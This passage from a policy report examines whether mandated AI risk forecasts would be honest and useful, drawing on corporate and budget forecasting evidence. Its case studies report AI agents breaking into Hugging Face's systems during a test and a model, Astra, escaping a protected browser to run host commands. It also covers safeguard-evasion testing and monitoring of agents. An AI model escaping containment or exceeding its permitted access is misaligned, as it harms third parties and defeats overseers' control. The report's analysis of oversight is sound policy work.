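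The experts worked in two groups, which interpreted the same tasks differently. One group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought real attacks involve many connected problems, so skill at isolated puzzles would add little. Someone who correctly predicted the sharp rise in Cybench scores in 2025 would still have had to decide which group was right.

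Murray and colleagues used only five experts' answers and told the experts to assume that the criminals already had access to the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole chains, which can contain tens of quantities. Experts estimate each quantity at five levels of AI capability, discuss their answers and then estimate again. A chain with 30 quantities would require 300 estimates from each expert, and some would be out of date by the time the expert finished.

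AI could do some of this work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used AI models as simulated experts, and the models' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But the models' estimates tended to be closer to those of the more cautious experts, so they may have understated the total risk. They also sometimes implied that a more capable model would pose less risk, while the human experts' estimates did not.

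The EU Code already directs companies to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has not agreed on what those methods are. Two companies that forecast the same date for a capability could therefore give the AI Office very different estimates of the danger, even if both used defensible methods.

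### Why extinction estimates differ

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Estimates also varied within each group. The middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12% among the AI experts and from almost zero to 1% among the superforecasters.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their careers among colleagues who agree. Narayanan and Kapoor trust superforecasters somewhat more, because superforecasters practise combining evidence from many fields. But they suspect that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, which could raise superforecasters' estimates too.

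These explanations are all reasons why estimates might be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. One such reason is that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Someone who expects slow progress will tend to give a lower chance of extinction by 2100.

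Forecasters who agreed on the speed of progress would probably still disagree about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor found that forecasters had no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. The forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other and were offered money if they succeeded, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of their disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

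### How many forecasts would reveal an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim that scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks with a thought experiment about two forecasters. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both receive a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

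Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events have a true probability below the floor, and on those F's average advantage is of order ε. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of order ε², or 0.0001 per forecast. Chance has a much larger effect, because each score has a variance of about 0.1. The noise in an average of *N* scores is √(0.1/*N*), which has to be well below ε². *N* must therefore be of order

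1/ε⁴ = 100 million

This leaves out constant factors, and including them gives about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure under the Brier score is on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

But they assume that F and G forecast different events, so most of the noise comes from ordinary events on which both are equally good. A regulator could ask them the same questions. Their scores would then be identical on every event with a true probability above 1%, and only the rarer events would separate them. For an event with true probability *p* below ε:

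- if it does not happen, F gains about ε − *p* on G
- if it happens, F loses about ln(ε/*p*) to G

Averaged over all events, F's expected lead per forecast is ε²/4, and the variance of that lead is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected total lead has to equal 1.645 standard deviations:

*N* × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × ε²/4)

*N* = 4 × 1.645² ÷ ε² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

Counting the events gives the same answer. Of 108,000 events, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%. Their average probability is 0.5%, so about 5.4 of them happen. F gains about 5.4 points from the events that don't happen and loses an average of 0.5 points on each one that does, about 2.7 in total. The expected lead is therefore 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.64, which gives the required ratio. Because so few events happen, the normal approximation is off, and an exact calculation gives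 about 136,000 events.

The 108,000 forecasts needed are roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, but still far more than any mandate would collect. If 15 companies each forecast four risks twice a year, the regulator would receive 120 forecasts a year and need about 900 years to collect that many. It could cut the number needed to about 1,100, or about nine years of forecasts, by asking only about events with a true probability below 1%, but only if the events were independent and it could identify them in advance.

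A regulator would have the same difficulty with a risk that it can observe only once a year. The chance of a century without a major epidemic is 74% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 22% if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially considered the two risk figures equally likely would, after such a century, still give the higher one a 23% chance of being correct.

A single figure can also hide a forecaster's doubt that there is any real risk. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by stating about 0.5%.

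### What a regulator could ask and check

A regulator can learn more by asking about each link separately. The table gives examples for biology:

| Link | Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | What will the developer's best model score on a fixed virology test by December? | An outside laboratory runs the test |
| Real-world ability | How much further will novices get in set laboratory tasks with the model than without it? | Researchers run a randomised trial |
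| Access | How many hours will expert testers need to get round the model's refusals? | The testers try |
| Intent | How many serious plots will security agencies record? | Agencies count them, though they will miss some |
| Safeguards | What share of suspicious test orders will DNA suppliers refuse? | Officials place the orders |
| Damage | How many people would an epidemic kill? | Nobody can check this without an epidemic |

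Developers are well placed to forecast test scores and access. Independent forecasters could join developers in predicting trial results, and governments would have to estimate intent and damage themselves.

For the trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Smaller groups would give useful results if researchers measured how far people got as well as whether they finished. Researchers would also have to publish the results quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after their trial ended, and by then companies had released newer models.

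A regulator could still ask for the annual probability of an epidemic, with a separate estimate for each link in the chain of events leading to one. It could not usefully score the overall estimate for accuracy, but it could see which link accounts for most of the risk and whether a new trial result should change the estimate. If a trial found that a developer's model made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the developer kept its estimate at 0.3%, officials could ask it to explain why.

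## Whether developers would forecast honestly under a mandate

Officials can ask a developer to explain its estimate, but they can't see what its staff believe. A developer gains by naming a late date if an early one would bring stricter duties, though it may gain from an early date when it is raising money, because investors pay for fast progress. Nobody seems to have studied AI forecasts filed under a legal duty, so the closest evidence comes from companies that have to forecast their profits and governments that forecast their budgets.

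### How a duty bends a forecast

Take a developer that believes there is a probability *p* that its next model will reach cyber level 3 within a year, and reports *r*. Under the Brier score, misreporting costs it (*r* − *p*)² on average. If inspections and other duties grow with the reported probability, the report also costs it *B* × *r*, where *B* is the cost of reporting 100% instead of 0%. Its total loss is

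(*r* − *p*)² + *B* × *r*

A small increase in *r* changes this loss at a rate of 2(*r* − *p*) + *B*. The loss is lowest where that rate is zero, which gives

*r* = *p* − *B*/2

With a belief of 0.6 and *B* = 0.4, the developer does best by reporting 0.4. If it reported honestly, it would lose 0.24, all from regulation. If it reports 0.4, it loses 0.04 in score and 0.16 from regulation, for a total loss of 0.20. Lowering the report from 0.6 to 0.59 loses it only 0.0001 in score and saves it 0.004 in regulation.

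The developer subtracts 20 percentage points from any belief above 20% and reports zero for anything lower. Low-probability warnings are therefore the first to disappear, though they can be enough to justify a cheap safeguard. A regulator that knew *B* could add the 20 points back, but it couldn't tell a developer that believes 5% from one that believes 15%, because both report zero.

It may not know which way the forecast is biased. If investors see the forecast and reward a high number by *A* × *r*, the developer's best report becomes *p* − (*B* − *A*)/2. With *A* = 0.6, the same developer reports 70%.

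Many laws impose a duty at a threshold instead of on a sliding scale. If a forecast of 20% or more triggers a duty as burdensome as losing 0.04 points of score, a developer whose true estimate is *p* can avoid the duty by reporting just under 20%. Doing so lowers its expected score by about (*p* − 0.2)², which is less than 0.04 for any *p* between 20% and 40%, so officials would receive a cluster of forecasts at 19%.

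### What would make honesty pay

The table shows what a developer that believes 60% would report under different rules. *B* is 0.4 except in the last row.

| Rule | Best report |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 40% |
| The score counts half as much | 20% |
| The score counts four times as much | 55% |
| Expected fine of 0.3 × the gap between belief and report | 55% |
| Expected fine of 0.4 × the gap, or more | 60% |
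| Investors reward a high number (*A* = 0.6) | 70% |
| No duty depends on the forecast | 60% |

Larger penalties for inaccurate forecasts reduce the distortion but never remove it, and they are expensive for developers. If the duties cost €20 million, the regulator would have to multiply the Brier score by €200 million to hold the distortion to five percentage points. A developer that honestly reported 60% would then pay an average of €48 million because the event was uncertain. The regulator could avoid this by subtracting an independent forecast's score from the developer's. The developer would pay only when its forecast scored worse than the independent one, and its incentives would stay the same because it can't control that forecast. If the independent forecast is 50% and the true probability is 60%, an honest developer expects to gain €2 million.

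Scores also arrive late, so a manager who expects to leave before a three-year forecast resolves will care less about its score. The table's second row shows this case.

In the calculation, it works better to fine a company for stating something it did not believe. If the expected fine rises as fast as the savings from lying, even a small lie isn't profitable. But the regulator has to prove what the company believed, using emails, budgets, security plans or testimony from staff. A company could make this harder by having nobody write down an estimate, so the law would also have to require it to keep records of how it reached its forecast.

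Keeping forecasts confidential can make them more honest or less. Developers no longer have to fear alarming customers, but investors also can't reward them for what they forecast. For example, a developer that would publish a forecast of 70% might privately tell a regulator 40%, even though 70% is closer to what it believes.

The surest way to keep developers' forecasts honest is to tie their duties to something else, such as test results or an independent forecast. Tying the duties to a pooled industry forecast would also help, because one company's answer would then have little effect on its own costs. The drawback is that officials couldn't act directly on a developer's own warning.

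### Profit forecasts in Japan

The Tokyo Stock Exchange expects listed companies to forecast next year's sales and profits when they announce this year's results. The law doesn't require the initial forecast, but nearly every company makes one. *Management Forecasts in Japan* (Kato, Skinner and Kunimura, 2009) reports forecasts in 38,068 of the 40,647 cases in its sample, which runs from 1997 to 2007.

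The initial forecasts were too high on average. Managers lowered them during the year, so that most companies met or beat their final forecast. Kato and colleagues found more optimism in companies that were performing badly, were smaller, had more of their shares owned by insiders, or had been too optimistic before. They concluded that concern for reputation isn't enough to keep managers' forecasts accurate.

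The average error was modest. Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto (2022), in *Managerial discretion over initial earnings forecasts*, studied a later and longer period and found that initial forecasts exceeded actual profits by an average of 0.8% of the company's assets, with a median of 0.2%. The higher average suggests that a minority of companies made large errors. Hah, Kim and Cho (2011), in *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses*, traced 61.6% of the total bias to the 5.25% of companies that were avoiding a forecast of a loss.

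Optimism alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since managers may believe their own forecasts. Iwasaki and colleagues looked for signs of intent and found that unusually few companies forecast a small fall in profit, while unusually many forecast a small rise. They also predicted each company's profit from the accounts and share price available when the manager made the forecast, and treated the difference between the two forecasts as the manager's discretion. Companies that used this discretion to avoid forecasting a fall went on to perform worse, which suggests that they had inflated their forecasts rather than relied on good news that only the manager knew.

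Investors discounted these forecasts only in part. Kato and colleagues found that share prices reacted to a forecast according to how credible it looked. But Iwasaki and colleagues found that companies that avoided forecasting a fall had higher share returns, even when they did so by inflating the forecast. *Credibility of management earnings forecasts and future returns* (Kitagawa and Shuto, 2016) found that an investor who bought the companies with the least inflated forecasts and bet against those with the most inflated would have made consistent abnormal profits. Those profits would not have existed if investors had recognized the inflation at once.

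Waseda University's *Firms Raise the Bar After Missing the Target* (2025) describes a study of 3,273 listed Japanese companies over 12 years. Companies that missed a target often set an overambitious one for the following year. They missed about 65% of those, but their shares still rose when they announced the new targets. Large institutional shareholders and analysts curbed this overambition, and investors began to react badly as companies kept missing targets. An AI regulator would have to apply similar scrutiny by comparing each new forecast with the developer's last few.

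### The same number for two audiences

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a manager's optimistic forecast is sincere or strategic, because they can't observe what the manager believes. A mandatory survey in Japan provides a way to tell. Since 2004, the Ministry of Finance has asked companies for sales and profit forecasts at about the same time as they publish their own. The answers are confidential, and by law no government agency can use them to take legal action against the company.

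Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan (2020), in *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?*, compared managers' public forecasts with their confidential ones. Both were too optimistic on average, so managers erred even when they had little reason to mislead anyone. But the public forecasts were lower than the confidential ones. Managers whose pay depended more on bonuses lowered their public forecasts further, which made the forecasts easier to beat. In contrast, companies that named a shortage of finance as their main business problem, especially those that relied on selling shares, were more optimistic in public than in private.

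This need not contradict the inflated forecasts that Iwasaki and colleagues found, because companies have reasons to push forecasts in either direction. Which reason is stronger depends on whether they currently need investors' money. AI developers raise a great deal of money, and one might plausibly give investors an early date in the same month that it gives the AI Office a late one.

A rule could require developers to file, with each forecast, whatever they have told investors and their board about the same capability, and to explain any difference. A regulator could also copy the Japanese survey by having a statistical agency collect a second, confidential forecast that nobody may use against the company. With only a handful of developers, the agency could not publish much, but it could tell the regulator whether the official forecasts predicted later dates than the confidential ones.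 If the two agreed and both turned out wrong, the cause would more likely be poor forecasting than deceit.

### Forecasts triggered by a threshold in China

China requires a listed company to issue an earnings forecast only if it expects its profit to rise or fall by at least 50%, expects a loss, or expects to return to profit after a loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of a Mixed Approach toward Management Earnings Forecasts*, examined the rule from 2004 to 2011. Between 81% and 85% of the companies that met one of these conditions issued a forecast, compared with 18% to 22% of the rest.

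The forecasts were useful, since share prices moved in the direction of the news and financial analysts disagreed less afterwards. Companies that had been forced to forecast one year were more likely to volunteer a forecast the next, and to publish it earlier, though these forecasts were no more accurate than other companies' voluntary ones. This gives some support to the idea that companies learn how to forecast under a mandate.

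But some companies appear to have adjusted their accounts so that profit fell by slightly less than 50%. A false forecast would have been risky, since a company that broke the rule could lose the right to issue shares for 12 months. An AI developer could similarly test its model with weaker tools or less computing power to keep the score just below the next tier. Both the forecast and the test result would then look accurate.

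Chinese forecasts are due by 31 January, a month after the financial year ends, so managers are estimating the result of a year that is already over. Huang and colleagues credit the rule with getting the news out at least three months before the deadline for annual reports. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer estimating a trained model's test scores before the full evaluation. The Chinese evidence is more encouraging about forecasts of that kind than about predicted dates two years away.

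### Legal protection and candour in the United States

The US Securities and Exchange Commission considered compulsory profit forecasts in the 1970s and decided to encourage voluntary ones. Companies that forecast still risked a lawsuit whenever their share price fell, so in 1995 Congress created a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. It protects a company from investors' lawsuits over a mistaken forecast in either of two main situations:

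- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ.
- The investors cannot prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

Several federal appeals courts have treated these as alternatives, so adequate warnings can protect even a forecast that its author did not believe.

This law would give AI developers limited help. It covers companies that already file reports with the Commission, which leaves out most privately held ones, and it excludes statements made in an initial public offering. It also applies only to private lawsuits under securities law, so a hospital that sued a developer after a cyberattack could still use the developer's forecast as evidence.

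Protecting people from lawsuits over their forecasts does not ensure that they say what they think. According to Transport Topics' *Company Earnings Guidance Is Wrong About 70% of the Time*, most of the American financial managers interviewed by researchers admitted to giving forecasts more cautious than their private expectations. Historically, about 75% of earnings surprises have been positive. Investors reward a company for beating its forecast, so managers have a reason to be cautious even when the law protects them.

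Removing the threat of lawsuits can make forecasts less honest. Kato and colleagues argue that Japanese managers can inflate their forecasts with little legal risk because investors there seldom sue. A safe harbour for AI forecasts would therefore work better if it used only the second test, which protects a developer that was sincerely wrong but not one that knew better. The first test would mainly lead developers to add pages of warnings. Lawyers would still favour vague wording under a mandate, but a regulator could limit this by requiring percentiles for a defined event.

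### Governments that forecast their own budgets

Politicians, like companies, can gain from a forecast that makes action look unnecessary. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms. The bias was also larger for forecasts further ahead. De Rugy's chart of his figures, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, shows an average error in the budget balance of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% at two years and 1.5% at three.

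Rules attached to the forecasts made the bias worse. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro governments that broke the limit kept forecasting that they would get back under it, every year until the crisis of 2010. The limit gave them a strong reason to forecast 2.9%, just as a 20% trigger would give a developer a reason to forecast 19%.

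Frankel thinks Chile may have solved the problem. Since 2000, independent expert panels have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit counts as temporary, and official forecasts have not been too optimistic, even in booms. But this is one country, and a government willing to give up control of its forecasts may already have been unusually prudent.

Britain went further in 2010, when it gave the official forecasts to a new Office for Budget Responsibility. Ministers still decide on taxes and spending, but the Office's independent committee is responsible for the forecasts. The Office has a legal right to the government information it needs, relies on civil servants for much of the detailed modelling, and publishes assessments of its past errors. Independence has not made it reliably accurate. For years it expected productivity growth to recover sooner than it did,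 and in November 2025 it lowered its productivity forecast again. But sincere errors are easier to correct than strategic ones, because the forecasters want to find them.

A similar body for AI would need the same right to inside information, including unpublished experiments. It would also need staff able to question the engineers who supplied that information, because the engineers could still choose what to emphasise.

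### Why AI forecasts would be harder to police

Profit forecasts are checked every year against audited accounts, under rules that the company doesn't write. Under the EU Code, a developer defines its own danger levels, chooses most of the tests and runs many of them itself. If it has forecast that its models won't reach the next level before 2028, it can make the forecast look right by holding back the test, testing with weaker tools or setting that level a little higher. Chinese managers appear to have manipulated profits despite auditors and accounting standards, and a developer has more freedom than they had.

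There are also far fewer AI forecasts to examine than the tens of thousands of cases that let the Japanese researchers find a break at zero. If a developer reports 40% whenever the true probability is 60%, a regulator needs about 40 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of noticing. A developer that forecasts four risks twice a year would take five years to produce that many, and its forecasts would not be independent. If the developer lowered its reports by only five points, the regulator would need about 600. Even with enough forecasts, the regulator could show only that they were too low, and the developer could reply that progress had surprised everyone, which has often been true.

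Outside testing would remove part of the difficulty. If an independent laboratory ran a fixed test on a fixed schedule, a developer could still lie about its expectations, but it could no longer arrange the result to match its forecast. Regulators will not soon have enough forecasts to prove bias statistically, so they would have to rely more on documents. If a developer had filed a forecast of 2029 for level 3, an email in which its security chief asks for money because "we will hit level 3 by spring" would be better evidence of dishonesty than several years of forecast scores.

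The finance evidence may overstate the problem in one respect. Many Japanese managers inflated their forecasts because doing so raised their companies' share prices the same day. If a mandate only required developers to report information, and imposed no duties based on what they reported, they would have much less to gain by lying to the regulator, though they might still fear leaks and future rules.

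### Forecasts that are also goals

A company can influence whether its own forecast comes true, so the forecast may be a target as well as a prediction. Otomasa, Shiiba and Shuto (2017) found in *Management Earnings Forecasts as a Performance Target in Executive Compensation Contracts* that Japanese companies' profit forecasts can serve as targets for executives' pay. An executive who earns a bonus for reaching the forecast would want it to be low, while one who wants to motivate staff or impress investors would want it to be high.

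In October 2025, OpenAI announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it might completely fail to meet them. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

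This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, even though the forecast appears to have come true almost to the day. OpenAI chose the goal, could direct staff and computing power towards it, and judged the result. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Under a stricter definition of the goal, OpenAI might have reached it months later, and it had a strong incentive to prefer a definition under which it succeeded on time.

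The second goal matters more to a regulator. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement by acting as a superhuman research scientist. An automated AI researcher might fall short of that, but it would be close enough for the AI Office to ask how the two definitions differ. OpenAI's public summary for the EU gives no date for reaching any tier, so the March 2028 goal is the closest thing outsiders have to one.

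A developer's public goal is not necessarily its median forecast, since a company may set a goal that it expects to miss. Even if OpenAI privately gives itself only a 30% chance of meeting its March 2028 goal, a safeguard that takes a year to put in place should be under way by March 2027. A forecast requirement could ask a developer for the probability that it will meet each of its public goals, and for the date it would expect to meet each one without giving it special priority. Public goals also make some lies harder. A developer that tells investors and recruits it is aiming for March 2028 would struggle to defend a filing that gives itself a 1% chance of reaching that goal before 2030.

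Well before March 2028, the developer and the regulator would also need to agree on which research tasks the system must complete, how much help people may give it, and who will run the test.

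## Whether forecasts improve risk management or displace it

An honest and accurate forecast reduces risk only if it leads someone to build a safeguard sooner. The EU's timeline clause is too new for us to tell whether this happens, and the estimates filed under it are secret. The best evidence comes from warnings that OpenAI published voluntarily in 2025 and 2026, a promise that Anthropic withdrew, and a stress test that US law imposed on two mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis.

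### A warning about biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help people with basic training to create biological or chemical threats.

The models of early 2025 were below that level. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rated a web-research tool "Medium" in February, and in April OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category it tracked. The June notice gave no date or probability for reaching the level. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

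Twenty-nine days after the notice, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its users, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

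The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on hard virology questions. OpenAI also quizzed people without a biosafety background about making anthrax. They scored about 37% with the agent and 38% without it, though the study could detect only a large effect.

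OpenAI had started on the safeguards well before it published the notice. By June it had put early versions on o3 and other models it did not class as High. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked these early versions over four rounds and found seven methods that later also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. On difficult prompts written by specialists, the agent's own training led it to respond safely 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini. OpenAI added automated monitors that checked all the agent's traffic.

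Expecting its models to reach the level led OpenAI to start early and have safeguards in place at launch, as supporters of forecasting hope, though no law had required it to forecast. The forecast was less useful to people outside the company. In June, OpenAI warned that other developers might take fewer precautions and called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders. A DNA supplier that first learned of the danger from that notice had 29 days before the launch, but "upcoming models" could as easily have meant a launch a year away.

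A forecast filed with o3 in April would have given officials about three months' notice, and a probability would have helped them decide how urgently to act. But three months is too short to pass a new law, and a forecast made much earlier might have put the chance too low, as most respondents to the 2025 survey did.

### Two warnings about hacking

OpenAI gave a similar warning about hacking on 10 December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' scores in hacking competitions had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company told reporters that upcoming models were likely to reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company also pointed to models' ability to work on their own for longer, which could make brute-force attacks easier. The first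 model that OpenAI treated as High in hacking followed in February 2026.

By December, outsiders could have seen the danger in the published scores. A warning would have been more useful in August, when the score was 27%, but to give one then, OpenAI would have had to predict a 49-point rise in three months.

The third warning, on 7 August 2026, concerned a model that already existed. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the company's highest level for hacking capability. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

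The new controls were not ready everywhere. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while engineers moved them to more isolated systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In one test, it had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

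OpenAI also stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but this followed a separate incident in July. During a test of hacking skills, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

| Warning | Basis | Time until OpenAI applied the level |
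|---|---|---|
| Biology, High (June 2025) | Expected successors to o3 | 29 days |
| Hacking, High (December 2025) | Rising test scores | About two months |
| Hacking, Critical (August 2026) | Tests of an existing model | 25 days |

The if-then commitment succeeded in the August case, since a test result led OpenAI to stop work and strengthen its controls. But OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and some of Astra's development took place before the new controls existed. Either OpenAI had not expected to reach that level so soon, or it had expected to and had not finished preparing. Its public statements don't show which. If OpenAI was caught by surprise, it needs better forecasts, but if it already had the information, it needed someone to make it act.

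A forecast on file would distinguish them, and the AI Office may have one. OpenAI signed the EU Code, so it should have estimated when its models would exceed the highest hacking tier they had reached. In the August case, therefore, a mandate may already have applied, yet the controls were not built in time. The case would be a poor test of enforcement, because the Commission had held its powers for only five days when OpenAI issued its warning.

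An earlier start might have cost OpenAI little. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Ten weeks of monitoring therefore takes as much computing as two weeks of that activity:

10 weeks × 20% = 2 weeks

If OpenAI had begun monitoring all of Astra's tool use at the end of May, ten weeks before its announcement, the extra computing used would have been about equal to the computing lost by pausing the same activity for two weeks. Monitoring for a full year before the announcement would have been equivalent to a pause of about ten weeks. These figures are rough because the overhead varies between workloads and a pause also delays products. But they show why a company would want a reasonably accurate date even if it considered only its own costs.

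### Intrusions that a date would not have prevented

The unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026 have largely been blamed on misconfigured tests and weak containment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week later. OpenAI responded by monitoring its agents more closely and isolating its test environments.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It later evaluated the safeguards used in its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. The company already had suitable safeguards but wasn't using them in the test, so it didn't need more time to invent them.

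A forecast of the next danger level would also have drawn attention to the wrong model. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the High level, which OpenAI had already reached in February. Astra, the model that reached Critical, was not involved. A regulator that spent July asking when OpenAI would reach Critical could have missed the more useful question of whether the company's existing High models could get out of their test environments.

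### A promise withdrawn before it was needed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not necessarily pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this condition is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead.

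Anthropic had not changed its mind about how fast AI was moving. Its new safety roadmap listed early 2027 as a possible date for automating AI research, and the company timed many of its safety goals accordingly. The forecast gave staff deadlines, but it did not stop the company from loosening the promise that would have applied if they missed them. Forecasting may even make such changes more likely, because a company that expects to reach a danger level next year, and doubts that its safeguards will be ready, has a reason to rewrite the promise this year. No public evidence shows that this was Anthropic's motive.

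Holden Karnofsky, who argued for if-then commitments in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, had pushed since February 2025 for the company to revise its policy. He says that Anthropic cannot rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and that revising it takes a long time and a lot of effort. He also thinks it helps that the company's new Risk Reports do not automatically block a release, because staff have less reason to slant what they write. A forecast mandate faces the same trade-off, because staff may be more candid in a forecast that has no consequences, but readers then have to trust the company to act on it.

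The change fits a wider pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave Anthropic the highest score of twelve companies, had already found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors', which could let standards fall across the whole industry. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. A company can add an excellent forecast to a policy like this and still not be required to act when the forecast date arrives.

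A forecasting mandate could make it harder for a company to justify weakening its safeguards. Suppose a company forecasts a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous capability level within a year, then weakens the safeguards for that level. The regulator could require it to explain why and to describe what will protect the public instead. The regulator could not ask this without knowing how close the company thought it was to that level.

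### A stress test that companies always passed

The strongest evidence that official forecasts can create false confidence comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee American mortgages. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and directed it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus 30% to cover management and operations risk.

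The test worked in three steps:

- A statistical model estimated how likely each type of mortgage was to default or be repaid early in each quarter. It used the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower owed more than the house was worth, among other things.
- OFHEO ran the companies' current mortgages through the model, assuming that house prices would follow the path they had taken in one southern region from 1984 to 1993.
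- It subtracted the resulting losses from the companies' income to find how much capital they needed.

OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. That year Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

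In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual figure was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

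This comparison used actual house prices and interest rates, so the model's error came from its assumptions about how borrowers behave. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues then tried better versions of the model. The table shows when each version's estimated losses would have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of the mortgages, and how large those losses were by the time of the takeover:

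| Version of the model | Losses exceed the minimum | Losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Updated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

The test also assumed too mild a crisis. House prices fell by 11% in its scenario and by 18% in reality, and in the scenario they rose for the first two and a half years. Given the actual fall in prices, the best version of the model would have shown a shortage of capital in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. This result depends on hindsight, since few people expected so large a fall, but the quarterly updates used only data available at the time.

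An earlier warning might not have prevented the crisis. Frame and colleagues point out that the companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly or lend less, which could have worsened the housing slump.

### What kept the test from improving

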